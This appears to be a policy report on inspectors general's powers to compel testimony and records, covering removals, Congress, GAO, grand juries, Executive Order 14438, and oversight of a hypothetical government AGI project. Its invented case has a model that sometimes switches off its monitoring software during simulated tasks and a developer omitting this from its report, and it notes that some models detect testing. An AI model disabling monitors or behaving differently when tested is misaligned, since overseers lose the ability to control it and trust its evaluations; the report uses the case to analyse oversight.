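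Removing an IG does not cancel the office's subpoenas. An acting IG takes over, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2022 law restricts that role to certain officials from the IG community. But the new IG can let a subpoena drop by not asking the Justice Department to enforce it. Six of the first eight IGs whom President Trump appointed after January 2025 had held political or policy posts in one of his administrations. One is Cheryl Mason, who was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs (VA) until the month before she became the VA's IG. A former adviser can still be a tough investigator, and nothing on record shows that Mason has dropped an inquiry to protect her former boss, though outsiders would find it hard to tell if she did.

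The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* could affect attempts to strengthen protections for IGs. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. His lawyers argued that Congress cannot limit the President's reasons for removing such officials. If they are right, a list of permitted grounds like the one in H.R. 2662, the 2021 House bill, would probably be invalid for IGs too. The present rules are easier to defend because they make the President wait and explain but don't restrict the reasons. The case also raised whether a judge can reinstate a removed official, as the eight IGs had asked Reyes to do.

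### Money, staff and access

In autumn 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget withheld funds that Congress had approved for CIGIE. The council furloughed 25 employees, and its website went offline for a time. Its acting chair, Tammy Hull, had warned Congress that the cut would disrupt 28 IG websites and stop whistleblowers from filing anonymous complaints through them. Pressure from the public and members of Congress, including Senator Charles Grassley, got some of the money released. Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reported that lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's moves to discourage whistleblowers.

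CIGIE does not issue subpoenas for the individual offices, so they could have kept investigating without it. The effects of losing it would have taken longer to appear, because many investigations start with a complaint. The council also has faults that withholding its money does not fix. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reported that supporters of abolishing it were relying on a GAO finding that it often missed requirements when it investigated allegations against IGs.

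IG offices have also shrunk. The average Cabinet department's office was 19% smaller in July 2026 than at the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service report covered in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). Pasternak puts the earlier fall in staff across all the offices at about 12%. The staff of the Department of Defense's IG, who has the broadest power over testimony, fell from 1,874 to 1,616. Contested interviews take a lot of lawyers' and investigators' time, so smaller offices will probably attempt fewer of them even if their legal powers stay the same.

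Agencies can also withhold their own records. In early 2026 the Homeland Security IG told Congress that the department had revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases, and that one refusal was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. He cannot subpoena his own department, so he had to rely on Congress to object. By statute, the heads of a few departments, including Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security, can also halt some of their IGs' investigations or subpoenas, mainly to protect national security and other sensitive matters.

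### Other bodies that can compel answers

An IG who cannot get an interview may be able to pass the question to someone with more power to compel an answer. The table compares the main options.

| Body | Who decides | Speed | Secrecy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | The chair or a majority of members | Often two or three weeks to answer a letter; years if a dispute goes to court | Hearings are mostly public | Acts only when the majority is interested |
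| GAO | The Comptroller General, usually after a request from Congress | Months for a typical audit | Most reports are public | Cannot generally make an individual testify |
| Grand jury | Federal prosecutors | Days or weeks to call a witness | Secret | Investigates only crimes |
| Civil investigative demand | The Attorney General or a delegate | Normally at least seven days' notice before testimony | Confidential, with some sharing inside government | Covers only suspected false claims |
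| Regulator | The agency's leaders | Weeks or months if the witness resists | Usually confidential until the agency acts | Reaches only matters that it regulates |

All of these bodies except GAO can call former officials and contractors' employees to testify. None of them has an IG's automatic access to an agency's files, so they often ask better questions when an IG has already reviewed those files.

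### Congress and the Oracle contract

The VA has been replacing its electronic health records since 2018, under a contract now held by the software company Oracle. The project has had technical faults and patient safety problems, and the VA paused most of the rollout in 2023. In August 2026, the VA announced it would add $17 billion to the ceiling of the ten-year, $10 billion contract. Mike Bost, the Republican who chairs the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, invited Oracle to send a witness to a hearing, but Oracle declined.

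On 2 September the committee voted 19–0 to subpoena Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and co-founder, and Mike Sicilia, its chief executive. Washington Technology's *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul's ballooning costs* attributes the motion to Maxine Dexter, an Oregon Democrat. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* reports that Oracle executives testified to the House and Senate veterans' committees in November and that Ellison is due to appear on 10 December. That is 99 days after the vote, well under half the time the VA's IG needed with the doctor in Helena.

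A public hearing suited this dispute because the VA IG's power to compel testimony had expired. In July 2022 Sicilia had told a Senate committee that Oracle would deliver the system without exceeding the contracted cost and would fix problems at its own expense. The VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, told the House committee in September that he had not known about that commitment. The IG could have subpoenaed Oracle's cost records, but it could not have made either executive explain what had happened to the promise.

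The vote was easy because members of both parties were angry. When the parties disagree, the majority decides, and the minority can only send letters. Each member usually gets only a few minutes to question a witness, enough to ask a chief executive about a broken promise but not to go through seven years of invoices.

A congressional committee gives a witness fewer protections than a court would. Committees do not need probable cause and can release documents without warning, and a company that objects to a request must raise the objection with the chair who made the request. According to a guide for contractors in the National Law Review (2026), Congress has long maintained that attorney-client privilege does not bind it, though recent court decisions have questioned this. A firm might therefore have to give a committee an internal investigation report that it could lawfully withhold from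 an IG.

Congress's power to compel testimony comes from its power to make laws, so a committee needs a legislative purpose. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026), which the law firm wrote for its contractor clients, considers this a narrow limit at most for contractors, because Congress can legislate on almost anything the government buys. A committee can also get immunity for a witness, by a two-thirds vote and a court order that the Attorney General can delay but not prevent. An IG cannot do this. Immunity can endanger a later prosecution, however. In 1990 the appeals court in Washington set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran–Contra affair because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced the witnesses at his trial.

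Congress has the same enforcement problem as an IG. Ignoring a committee's subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former advisers to President Trump, went to prison for it after the Biden administration prosecuted them. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) considers the present administration unlikely to bring such a case, but notes that the government has five years to bring one, a period that runs past the next presidential election.

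Either chamber can also go to court. The Senate can use a statute to enforce its subpoenas against private parties, including contractors. The House has to rely on a more general right to sue, and the results can come late. In June 2007 a House committee subpoenaed Harriet Miers about the dismissed US attorneys. She refused to testify, and she also refused to talk to the Justice Department's IG. A judge ruled against her in July 2008, but she did not testify until June 2009, after President Bush had left office.

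Most IGs cannot compel answers from an official who has resigned, but Congress can call that person more easily because they no longer work for an agency. In November 2026, White House Counsel Will Scharf directed agencies to get approval before their employees agree to testify. The White House could still claim that some of what a former official knows is privileged.

### The Government Accountability Office

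GAO belongs to Congress, and the President cannot remove the Comptroller General, who serves a single fifteen-year term. GAO can subpoena a contractor's records if a law or contract gives it access to them, and its own lawyers can go to court if the firm refuses. The executive branch therefore cannot block GAO by removing its head or declining to enforce its subpoenas, as it can with an IG.

GAO's power over people is weaker, because it generally cannot subpoena testimony and its contractual right to interviews covers only current employees. At the Oracle hearing, Carol Harris of GAO said its best estimate of the cost of running the VA's old records system was about $2 billion over two fiscal years, but her staff could verify only $1 billion of that. Even an auditor with full access to the files may be unable to verify costs that nobody recorded properly.

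GAO has also been cautious about suing. In 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit seeking records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because the Comptroller General had no standing to bring it, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law to strengthen GAO's right to sue agencies for records. Agencies still cooperate largely because they want to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them.

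### Grand juries and civil investigative demands

A grand jury can make almost anyone testify under oath, and the witness's lawyer has to wait outside. A judge can jail a witness who refuses. If the witness claims the Fifth Amendment privilege, prosecutors can get a court order that grants immunity and requires an answer. This is the only tool that would reliably have compelled testimony from the former VA employee who allegedly offered to help two companies win contracts, although prosecutors would have had to decide that his evidence justified granting him immunity.

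An IG's agents can see grand jury testimony while helping with the criminal case, but because it is secret, they generally need a judge's permission to use it in an audit report. Prosecutors also decide which witnesses to call, so an IG looking into poor management has little influence over the questions.

Prosecutors can misuse grand juries as well. In January 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed the Federal Reserve about building renovations and about testimony its chair, Jerome Powell, had given to the Senate. The government had offered no evidence of a crime, and Judge James Boasberg cancelled both subpoenas in March. A survey of such rulings in the National Law Review (2026) quotes his finding that their "dominant (if not sole) purpose" was to pressure Powell to yield to the President or resign. The ruling shows that judges will examine the motive for a subpoena when the evidence of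 bad faith is strong. That should reassure people who fear a partisan IG, but the Federal Reserve had excellent lawyers, and a retired regional manager might not be able to afford one to challenge a subpoena.

Congress authorized civil investigative demands under the False Claims Act partly because of grand jury secrecy. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), a case about a Navy contractor, the Supreme Court held that the Justice Department's civil lawyers could not see grand jury evidence without a court order. Three years later Congress let the Attorney General demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony in False Claims Act investigations. The department can send these demands to anyone who may have relevant information, including a former contracting officer, but only before it sues or decides whether to join a whistleblower's suit.

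The law expressly requires the recipient to answer written questions, so the department avoids the doubt about what "answers" means in the IGs' statute. An IG who suspects that a contractor overcharged can ask the department to send a demand, and can probably see the results while helping with the case. This would work well for questioning a billing manager who left the firm before the IG called. It wouldn't help an IG find out why a VA hospital hired a surgeon with a bad record, because nobody submitted a false claim.

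### A regulator and Freddie Mac's former finance chief

Until 9 June 2003, Vaughn Clarke was chief financial officer of Freddie Mac, a company Congress created to buy home loans from banks. The company was then correcting several years of misstated accounts. Its regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had just ordered a special examination, and it began trying to question Clarke in July.

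Vaughn Clarke's lawyers postponed his interview several times, first because of a medical conflict and later because of settlement talks. OFHEO issued three subpoenas. Clarke did not appear on the last scheduled date, 28 October 2003, and on 3 December the government asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland to enforce the subpoena. On 6 February 2004, Judge Deborah Chasanow ordered him to comply (*United States of America v. Vaughn Clarke*).

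Clarke argued that the examination was over, since OFHEO had published a report and settled with the company. He also said it had been a pretext for collecting evidence against him personally, because OFHEO had by then filed charges against him. Chasanow conceded that the record "may raise some suspicions", but wrote that the government's burden at this stage was slight and that a witness could not decide when an examination was complete. She called it a "dubious tactic" for him to cause the delays and then complain that OFHEO was still pursuing him.

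The result is encouraging for anyone who needs a former executive's testimony, because Clarke had to testify even though he had left the company and the regulator had already reached most of its conclusions. The decision would have been harder to get without a statute that expressly covered testimony, which most IGs lack. The regulator also had power over the whole company, whereas a software firm that sells to the government but operates in a lightly regulated market may have no regulator with a reason to call its former engineers.

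A regulator is also the wrong body to explain its own failures. OFHEO could ask Clarke how Freddie Mac had misstated its accounts, but the public might want to know why OFHEO had not noticed sooner, which is a question for an IG. President Trump removed the IG of OFHEO's successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, in November 2025, when the IG was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with him, according to Pasternak.

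### Executive Order 14438

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. They have named federal contracts as a main subject for investigation. On 20 November President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting*, which directs contractors to involve the White House before they answer Congress.

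Under President Trump's order, a contractor or subcontractor must immediately tell the White House and its agency about "any pending or future congressional request" concerning its communications or work with the executive branch. It must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers covered by executive privilege, the President's right to keep some confidential advice and deliberations from Congress and the courts. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of a firm that disobeys, or barring it from new ones. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) notes that the order does not define a congressional request or a federal contractor, and sets no time limit on the privilege review. A committee may therefore wait well past its deadline for an answer.

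The White House argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if Congress can easily get it. This argument has some merit, since a contractor's files may hold a President's confidential plans. Under earlier administrations, contractors also consulted agencies before answering Congress, and in 2020 some cited nondisclosure agreements as limiting what they could tell senators. But Holland & Knight considers the threat of penalties in an executive order new.

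The order gives a contractor no defence if it disobeys a valid subpoena, so the firm risks contempt. The privilege belongs to the President, and the appeals court that upheld Navarro's conviction held that his belief in the privilege did not excuse him from appearing. Justice Department opinions protect officials who withhold information on the President's instructions, but none covers private firms. Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026) notes that a firm also has no procedure for contesting the White House's decision.

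The order's instruction to withhold applies only to privileged communications, so a firm's invoices and test results should still be available to a committee. The Justice Department's August 2026 opinion on the President's private advisers, which laid the groundwork for the order, covered only confidential communications that relate to presidential decisions and involve the President or close aides. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* adds that someone has to apply those conditions to each communication separately. Few of a typical contractor's emails would meet them.

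Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order was "clearly unconstitutional". On 3 December Representative Jamie Raskin and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who are expected to lead two of the main investigating panels, asked the President to rescind it. They compared the threat to cancel contracts to a mafia boss's extortion, according to Independent en Español's *Demócratas piden a Trump que rescinda orden sobre respuestas de contratistas*. The order rests partly on a law about economical purchasing. Courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors in much of the country because they thought it exceeded his authority under that law.

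The order has little direct effect on IGs. Its duties apply to requests from Congress, and Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) quotes the order's stated policy of preventing "uncoordinated disclosures of information pursuant to congressional requests". The law firms' analyses describe no duty to notify the White House of an IG's subpoena or to withhold anything from an IG. The order also leaves the Federal Acquisition Regulation unchanged, so a firm that has promised to cooperate with investigators must still do so. The firm's employees keep their legal protection when they report wrongdoing to an IG or to Congress.

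The guidance, which OMB has to write, could complicate this. Steptoe's *New Executive Order Puts Federal Contractors At The Center Of Congressional Oversight* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 2 December. IGs often open a review because a member of Congress asked for one, as Grassley did over Charmain Bogue. A nervous contractor might then treat the IG's questions as a congressional request and wait for instructions. The problem is more serious for GAO, because it is part of the legislative branch and does much of its work at committees' request. OMB could settle both points with a sentence in the guidance excluding IGs and GAO.

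If the order holds, committees will have more reason to ask IGs for reviews, since an IG can demand a contractor's files without the notice that a committee's letter would trigger. But the IG still has to get the information to Congress. If the files include a contractor's emails with White House staff, the administration could claim privilege over them before the IG releases the report, and the President could remove an IG who published them anyway.

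## How the rules would apply to a government AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people at every kind of mental work. The US government has not announced its own project to build AGI. But the Departments of Defense and Energy already have agreements with many of the leading American AI companies, and several authors have published plans for a single national project. An IG would have only the ordinary powers over such a project, and much of the evidence would be both secret and privately held.

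### Agreements that already exist

On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements to run commercial AI models on its classified networks. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle, which was added a few hours later. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) attributes the absence of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to a dispute over safety restrictions on military use.

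The department's press release, quoted in DefenseScoop (2026), gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". The phrase covers what the department may do with the models and gives an IG no right to see the companies' records. That right depends on the type of agreement, and a commercial purchase would give an IG very little access.

Weak contract terms would matter less at the Department of Defense, because its IG can subpoena testimony from anyone outside the federal government. The IG could question a former Google engineer about how a model behaved on a classified network even if Google had not promised to cooperate. Questions about how Google trained the model beforehand with its own money would be harder to justify, since an IG's job is to examine the department's programmes. The IG would need to connect those questions to a programme, for example by examining whether officials had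 looked at the model's safety tests before they installed it.

The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. In the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, a White House official called the agreements research partnerships. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum with the department more modestly, as a way to explore further work together. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said of the mission's partnerships that "we don't go through a long process" (GovCIO, 2026).

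A memorandum like OpenAI's gives an IG little to examine until it leads to a project. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million in support by July 2026. A company that contributes to the mission without taking federal money would have a better argument against an IG's subpoena than one the department pays.

The terms are much stronger when the department does pay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted in July for teams that win Genesis funding, requires the recipient to give the department's IG "any information, documents, site access, or other assistance" for work related to the agreement. The recipient must keep its research records for three years after the final report and give the IG "unrestricted access" to them for audits, on written notice and during business hours.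 The recipient must also send the department a yearly list of everyone working on the project, so an IG would know whom to ask for.

The sample gives the IG more than the standard terms for a commercial purchase do, although other transaction agreements have a reputation for light oversight. Its definition of an "AI Artifact" even covers model weights, prompts, outputs and test suites, though it mainly serves to settle who owns them. But the sample has several gaps that a national AGI project would expose:

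- It does not mention interviews. An IG could argue that "other assistance" includes making staff available, and a firm could answer that Congress and the Federal Acquisition Regulation name interviews when they want them.
- Subcontractors have to accept only the terms that the law, department policy or the agreement expressly passes down to them. The IG's access article contains no such instruction.
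- It covers unclassified research only. The department would need different terms for a secret project.
- Either side can end the agreement without cause on thirty days' notice.

Under the sample, firms also may not use confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators. Any other confidentiality terms must preserve the right to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an IG. An engineer worried about a dangerous model would probably rely on that phrase, since a model can be dangerous without any fraud.

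### What the proposals contain about inspectors general

In 2024, Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The same year, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge under government leadership. He put the word in quotation marks himself, suggesting that he didn't expect the merger to be fully voluntary.

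The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposed several AGI "moonshots" in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. A general officer would lead one of them on a military base near Washington, and the President's AI czar would oversee it. The czar works for the President, so that oversight would not be independent. If the Department of Defense paid for the cluster, the department's IG could examine the project without any new law. The result would be different if the czar's own staff ran the project, because Congress has never created an IG for the White House.

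Other plans name overseers but leave out IGs. Forethought, a research organisation, warned in a report on AI-enabled coups that a single project would give a small group of people a dangerous lead over everyone else. It recommended that several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, oversee any centralised project, ideally along with allied nations. It also wanted independent auditors to have deep enough access to check the project's reports about itself. An IG is an obvious candidate for part of that job, but the President can remove an IG and is one of the people the safeguards are supposed to restrain.

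Officials are also considering such a project. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee to make the Department of Defense's policy on AGI. Its members include the vice chiefs of the armed services and several undersecretaries (DefenseScoop, 2025). Adding the department's inspector general, who might later have to audit the committee's decisions, would make little sense.

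In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina filed an amendment to the next defence bill that would make the department assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure" AGI project under its own leadership (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The assessment would have to examine the chain of command, size, location, staff, security, emergency plans and geopolitics. The list omits audits, IGs and access to companies' records. Terms covering these are easiest to get before anybody signs a contract, so the study would be a good time to work them out.

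Of these proposals, only Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses IGs in any detail. She expects that a project under a defence contract would fall under the Department of Defense's IG, who could treat a catastrophic risk from AI as a danger to public health and safety. But she doubts that any existing IG office has the technical knowledge to test how well a project manages such risks. She therefore suggests a special inspector general, like the ones for Afghanistan and the bank rescue, with staff from independent AI safety organisations.

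Her proposal would help with projects that several departments share. But she describes IGs as able to subpoena the information they need, without distinguishing documents from testimony. A special IG given only the standard wording could not compel an engineer who had left to testify. The court in *Iannone* refused to read a power to subpoena witnesses into that wording, so Congress would have to grant it expressly.

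### A suppressed safety test

Suppose the Department of Energy runs a classified project to build an AGI model. The department pays a developer under a cost-reimbursement contract that contains the full ethics clause, and buys computing from a cloud company as a commercial service. The developer pays a small nonprofit $2 million to evaluate the model's safety.

In March the evaluator finds that during simulated tasks the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. In April the developer tells the department that the model passed, leaving this finding out of its report. In May the department's programme director resigns and joins the developer. In June the engineer who handled the evaluator's results also resigns. In July one of her former colleagues calls the IG's hotline.

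The Energy IG can subpoena documents but not testimony. The times in the table are estimates based on the document disputes that took two years or more and on the nine months the VA's IG needed to interview Maganito.

| Evidence or witness | Power that reaches it | Who can block or delay it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Subpoena to the developer; the cloud company's usage records as a check | Either firm, by objecting; the Justice Department, by not going to court | Weeks, or two years if a firm fights |
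| Internal messages | Subpoena to the developer; the department's own copies need none | The developer's lawyers, by claiming privilege; the Justice Department | One to three months, or two years |
| Model weights | Subpoena, though inspection on site is more realistic | The developer, on security grounds; the department, by withholding clearances | Several months |
| Current engineer | The ethics clause in the developer's contract | The engineer, by refusing | A few weeks |
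| Engineer who resigned | None for testimony; subpoena for papers she kept | The engineer | Weeks if she agrees; otherwise never |
| Former programme director | The department's files; the ethics clause, through the new employer | The director, by refusing | Days for the files; weeks for an interview, if it happens |
| Evaluator | Subpoena for its records; voluntary interviews | The evaluator; the developer, by citing a confidentiality agreement | Weeks |

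### Logs, messages and weights

Training logs are the records that software writes while a model trains, including its settings, errors and scores on regular tests. They count as "data in any medium", so the subpoena clearly covers them. The contract's audit clause is less useful because it gives access to the records behind the developer's costs, which would include the bill for computing time but not necessarily a safety score.

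The IG should send the subpoena to the developer first, because the cloud company may reply that the files belong to its customer, and the law that protects email held by outside providers also covers some other stored files. The ownership objection doesn't apply to the cloud company's own usage records, which could show, for example, that a large test ran for nine hours on 14 March, even if the developer has since lost the results.

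The IG's biggest problem with logs is that companies delete them automatically to save space, sometimes after a few weeks. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but a routine setting that erased the March files in May, before anybody had complained, probably is not. So on the day of the hotline call, the IG's office should tell both firms in writing to preserve the files, and send the subpoena afterwards. The letter is not a court order, but a firm that ignored it would have trouble claiming that a later deletion was innocent.

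Internal messages are the best evidence of why the finding disappeared, because they can show who asked for the edit to the April report, while the log can show only that somebody made it. The developer can withhold privileged messages. Messages between the developer and the department are on the department's servers, where the IG can read them immediately. An IG would sensibly start with those, before the developer knows about the investigation. Executive Order 14438, which routes congressional requests through the White House, does not apply to an IG's subpoena.

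A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. They are stored in computer files, so the statute's wording covers them too. A judge would still ask whether the demand was unreasonably burdensome. The developer would argue that the weights are its most valuable secret and that every extra copy gives foreign governments another chance to steal them. This is a serious objection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without the government's help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

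An IG usually does not need to remove the weights from the developer's site. The office could ask the developer to keep the exact version that the evaluator tested in March and to record its hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. An expert could then examine that version inside the developer's secure site and repeat the test on it, while a version from July might behave differently. Weights alone would not prove that anyone hid a result, because they contain no record of who read which report.

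### The four witnesses

The developer must give the IG access to the engineer who still works there, because she may know about an offence. The developer may have broken the False Claims Act if it billed the department for a test report it knew was false. The engineer can still refuse to talk, but she would risk her job. The employee who called the hotline has already chosen to talk and is legally protected against reprisals. Many suppressed results would reach an IG only through such a call.

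The Energy IG cannot compel the engineer who resigned to testify, though she is the person most likely to know whether the omission was a mistake. The IG can subpoena any files she kept, but she might be able to invoke the Fifth Amendment. Justice Department lawyers could question her under a civil investigative demand, because a false report may mean a false claim, but the IG would not control that decision. This approach would also fail if the developer had told the Energy Department about the result by phone and the department had then decided to ignore it.

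The ethics clause could apply to the programme director again once he joined the developer, particularly if he discussed a job there while supervising its contract, which can be a crime. The possibility of prosecution also gives him good reason to claim the Fifth Amendment. His emails up to May are still in the department's files, so the IG could at least establish whether he received the evaluator's finding.

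The evaluator's $2 million subcontract is too small to include the ethics clause, but the IG can still subpoena the evaluator's report, test transcripts and correspondence with the developer. A confidentiality agreement between two private parties does not defeat a valid subpoena, though it may make the evaluator's staff nervous about volunteering anything. Most evaluators would probably welcome a subpoena because it lets them hand over the files without seeming to betray a client. The developer has no control over the evaluator's copy of the March result, which could settle the central question within weeks.

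If the Department of Defense ran the project instead, its IG could subpoena all four witnesses after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice. The engineer who resigned could delay for about nine months, but a judge would probably order her to appear. However, the Secretary of Defense can halt some of the IG's investigations on national security grounds, and could easily make that argument about a classified AGI project. The Act gives the Secretary of Energy no such power, so the Energy Department's IG would have weaker subpoena power but be harder to stop.

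### Whether a subpoena can order a new test

If the March files are gone, the IG might want the developer to rerun the evaluator's test and report the score. But the subpoena power covers "production", which usually means handing over things that already exist.

Some requests fall between producing existing records and creating new evidence. Copying a log is plainly production. Searching a database of test results for the ones from March is probably production too, since otherwise a company could put any record out of reach by storing it in a database. Calculating a score from saved transcripts goes a little further, though it resembles the explanation of ledger codes that the ranchers in *Winters Ranch* had to supply. Giving the model new tasks creates new evidence. An IG investigating a faulty aircraft part could subpoena the part and break it in a laboratory, but could not use the subpoena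 to make the manufacturer conduct a new stress test.

An IG who wants a new test has three better routes:

- The department can order one as the developer's customer, if the contract allows it. The IG can recommend this but cannot give the order, and officials who would prefer not to know the answer may decline.
- An agreement with the Genesis wording would support an argument that a test is "other assistance". A contract that named testing would be much safer.
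- The IG can hire an expert to run the test on the preserved version of the model, inside the developer's site and on the developer's computers. The firm would have to consent or a judge would have to accept it as a way of producing the weights.

S. 2938, a bill on AI testing, could eventually give IGs another way to get information. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy, Congress Docket reports. A regular testing programme would put results in the government's own files, which an IG can get without a subpoena. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of the U.S. Congress (2026) circulated in June, has sections on audits by independent verification organisations and on protecting AI whistleblowers.

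A clean result on a repeat test in August would also not prove that the March result was wrong, because models give varying answers to the same task, and some can tell when they are being tested, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. The March transcripts would be much better evidence of what the model did and what the developer knew.

### If an intelligence agency ran the project

The intelligence community has its own IG under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has another. Both can reach contractors' staff more easily than most IGs can. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the community's IG has access to any employee of an intelligence agency's contractor when the IG needs that access to do the job. If the employee does not cooperate, the Director "shall take appropriate administrative actions", which can include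 loss of employment or the end of a contract.

The statute makes no exception for small firms or commercial suppliers and does not require suspicion of an offence. If an intelligence agency ran the hypothetical project, the IG could therefore call the current engineer without relying on the ethics clause. The statute would also cover the former programme director for as long as he worked for the developer, but not the engineer who resigned. It leaves open whether "a contractor" includes a subcontractor such as the evaluator.

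The section of the U.S. Code on the CIA's IG gives that office similar access to contractors' employees "whose testimony is needed". The penalty is weaker, because a failure to cooperate only gives the Director grounds to act. Neither IG can subpoena a witness. Their subpoena paragraphs repeat the general Act's list of documents, answers and data almost word for word, so the reasoning in *Iannone* also applies to them.

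The Director of National Intelligence and the CIA's Director can each prohibit any investigation or audit by their own inspector general in order to protect vital national security interests. The CIA's Director can also block an individual subpoena. Each has to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified statement of reasons within seven days, and the inspector general can add comments. This is a reasonable safeguard if the committees are alert, but the public would learn nothing about the decision.

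The CIA's IG must also tell the committees immediately if the office has tried every alternative and still cannot get significant documents. This duty does not explicitly cover witnesses the office cannot interview. Congress could easily add them, and the committees would then learn during the investigation that an engineer had refused to talk.

Secrecy also causes more ordinary delays. An investigator needs a clearance, and often separate permission to enter the compartment that holds the project's files. The intelligence community's IG has some protection because, by statute, classification alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse access to records. A department can still take months to approve a few investigators, even if it admitted dozens of contractors to the same programme in a week. The witness's lawyer may need a clearance too, and a judge may need to see classified material before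 deciding whether a question is relevant.

Very few people have a clearance, audit experience and enough knowledge of machine learning to read a training log. The intelligence community's IG and many other IGs can hire outside experts by contract. But the best-qualified people often work for the companies under investigation or for evaluators who depend on those companies for business.

### The Crawford–Grassley bill

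On 9 June 2026 Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026*. Senator Charles Grassley introduced a companion bill the same day. The legislation would give agents of the intelligence community's inspector general the law enforcement powers that other large inspector general offices have, such as the power to make arrests.

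The sponsors' main evidence is that the Justice Department declined to investigate more than 75% of the cases this IG referred to it. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) says the secrecy of intelligence work is a significant reason, because it hinders building the complete cases that prosecutors want. But the committee gives no comparable rate for other IGs, and prosecutors turn down many referrals for ordinary reasons such as weak evidence. Arrest powers would not declassify anything, but they might still help, since an office with its own criminal investigators could collect more evidence before asking prosecutors to take a case.

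The committee's announcement lists subpoenas among the tools that IGs typically use to build a case, but the bill adds no subpoena power, and this IG can already subpoena documents. In the invented case, agents with probable cause to suspect a crime could ask a judge for a warrant to search the former engineer's home computer, but they could not make her answer questions. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January 2027.

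### Changes that would help, and their costs

A department could make some improvements itself, before it signed anything. Others need a law.

| Change | What it adds in the invented case | Main cost | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access clauses in every agreement | Interviews with current staff at both firms and the evaluator; new tests on request | Some firms may refuse or charge more | The department |
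| Preservation of logs and model versions | The March results still exist in July | Storage, security risks and legal exposure for firms | The department |
| Exit agreements with a duty to testify | A claim on the engineer who resigned and on the programme director | Harder recruitment; awkward to enforce | The department, with each person's consent |
| Testimonial subpoena without an Attorney General veto | Sworn answers from all four witnesses, subject to the Fifth Amendment | Risk to prosecutions; burden on private people | Congress |

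An access clause could combine the wording of the Genesis sample with the interview right in the 2009 recession law, and extend both to subcontractors at every level. It should also cover tests, unpaid agreements and the period after an agreement ends, since a firm that can leave on thirty days' notice could otherwise end its obligations by leaving. How hard these terms would be to obtain depends on bargaining power. A government that wants the best model may have only three or four possible suppliers, and one of them could decline. However, the department already asks for broad access in its Genesis sample, which weakens the argument that no AI company would accept such terms.

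The clause's main weakness is that the department would enforce it. In the invented case, the department's programme director may have wanted the result to disappear. One answer is to stop payments automatically while a firm refuses the IG's request. This would put pressure on the firm, but it would also let a mistaken or partisan IG cut off funding for an important project. A short deadline for review by a judge or an independent board would reduce that risk.

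Preserving records costs little compared with training a large model. The contract should list what the firm must record, such as every safety test, its full transcript, the model version and the names of the people who received the result. A rule that only sets how long to keep records could lead a firm to write fewer of them, because, as Forethought points out, logging can expose a company to legal risk if someone later subpoenas the logs. The firm could send the department the hash of each test file on the day it created the file. The hash would let the department prove that the file existed and detect any later change without holding the file itself.

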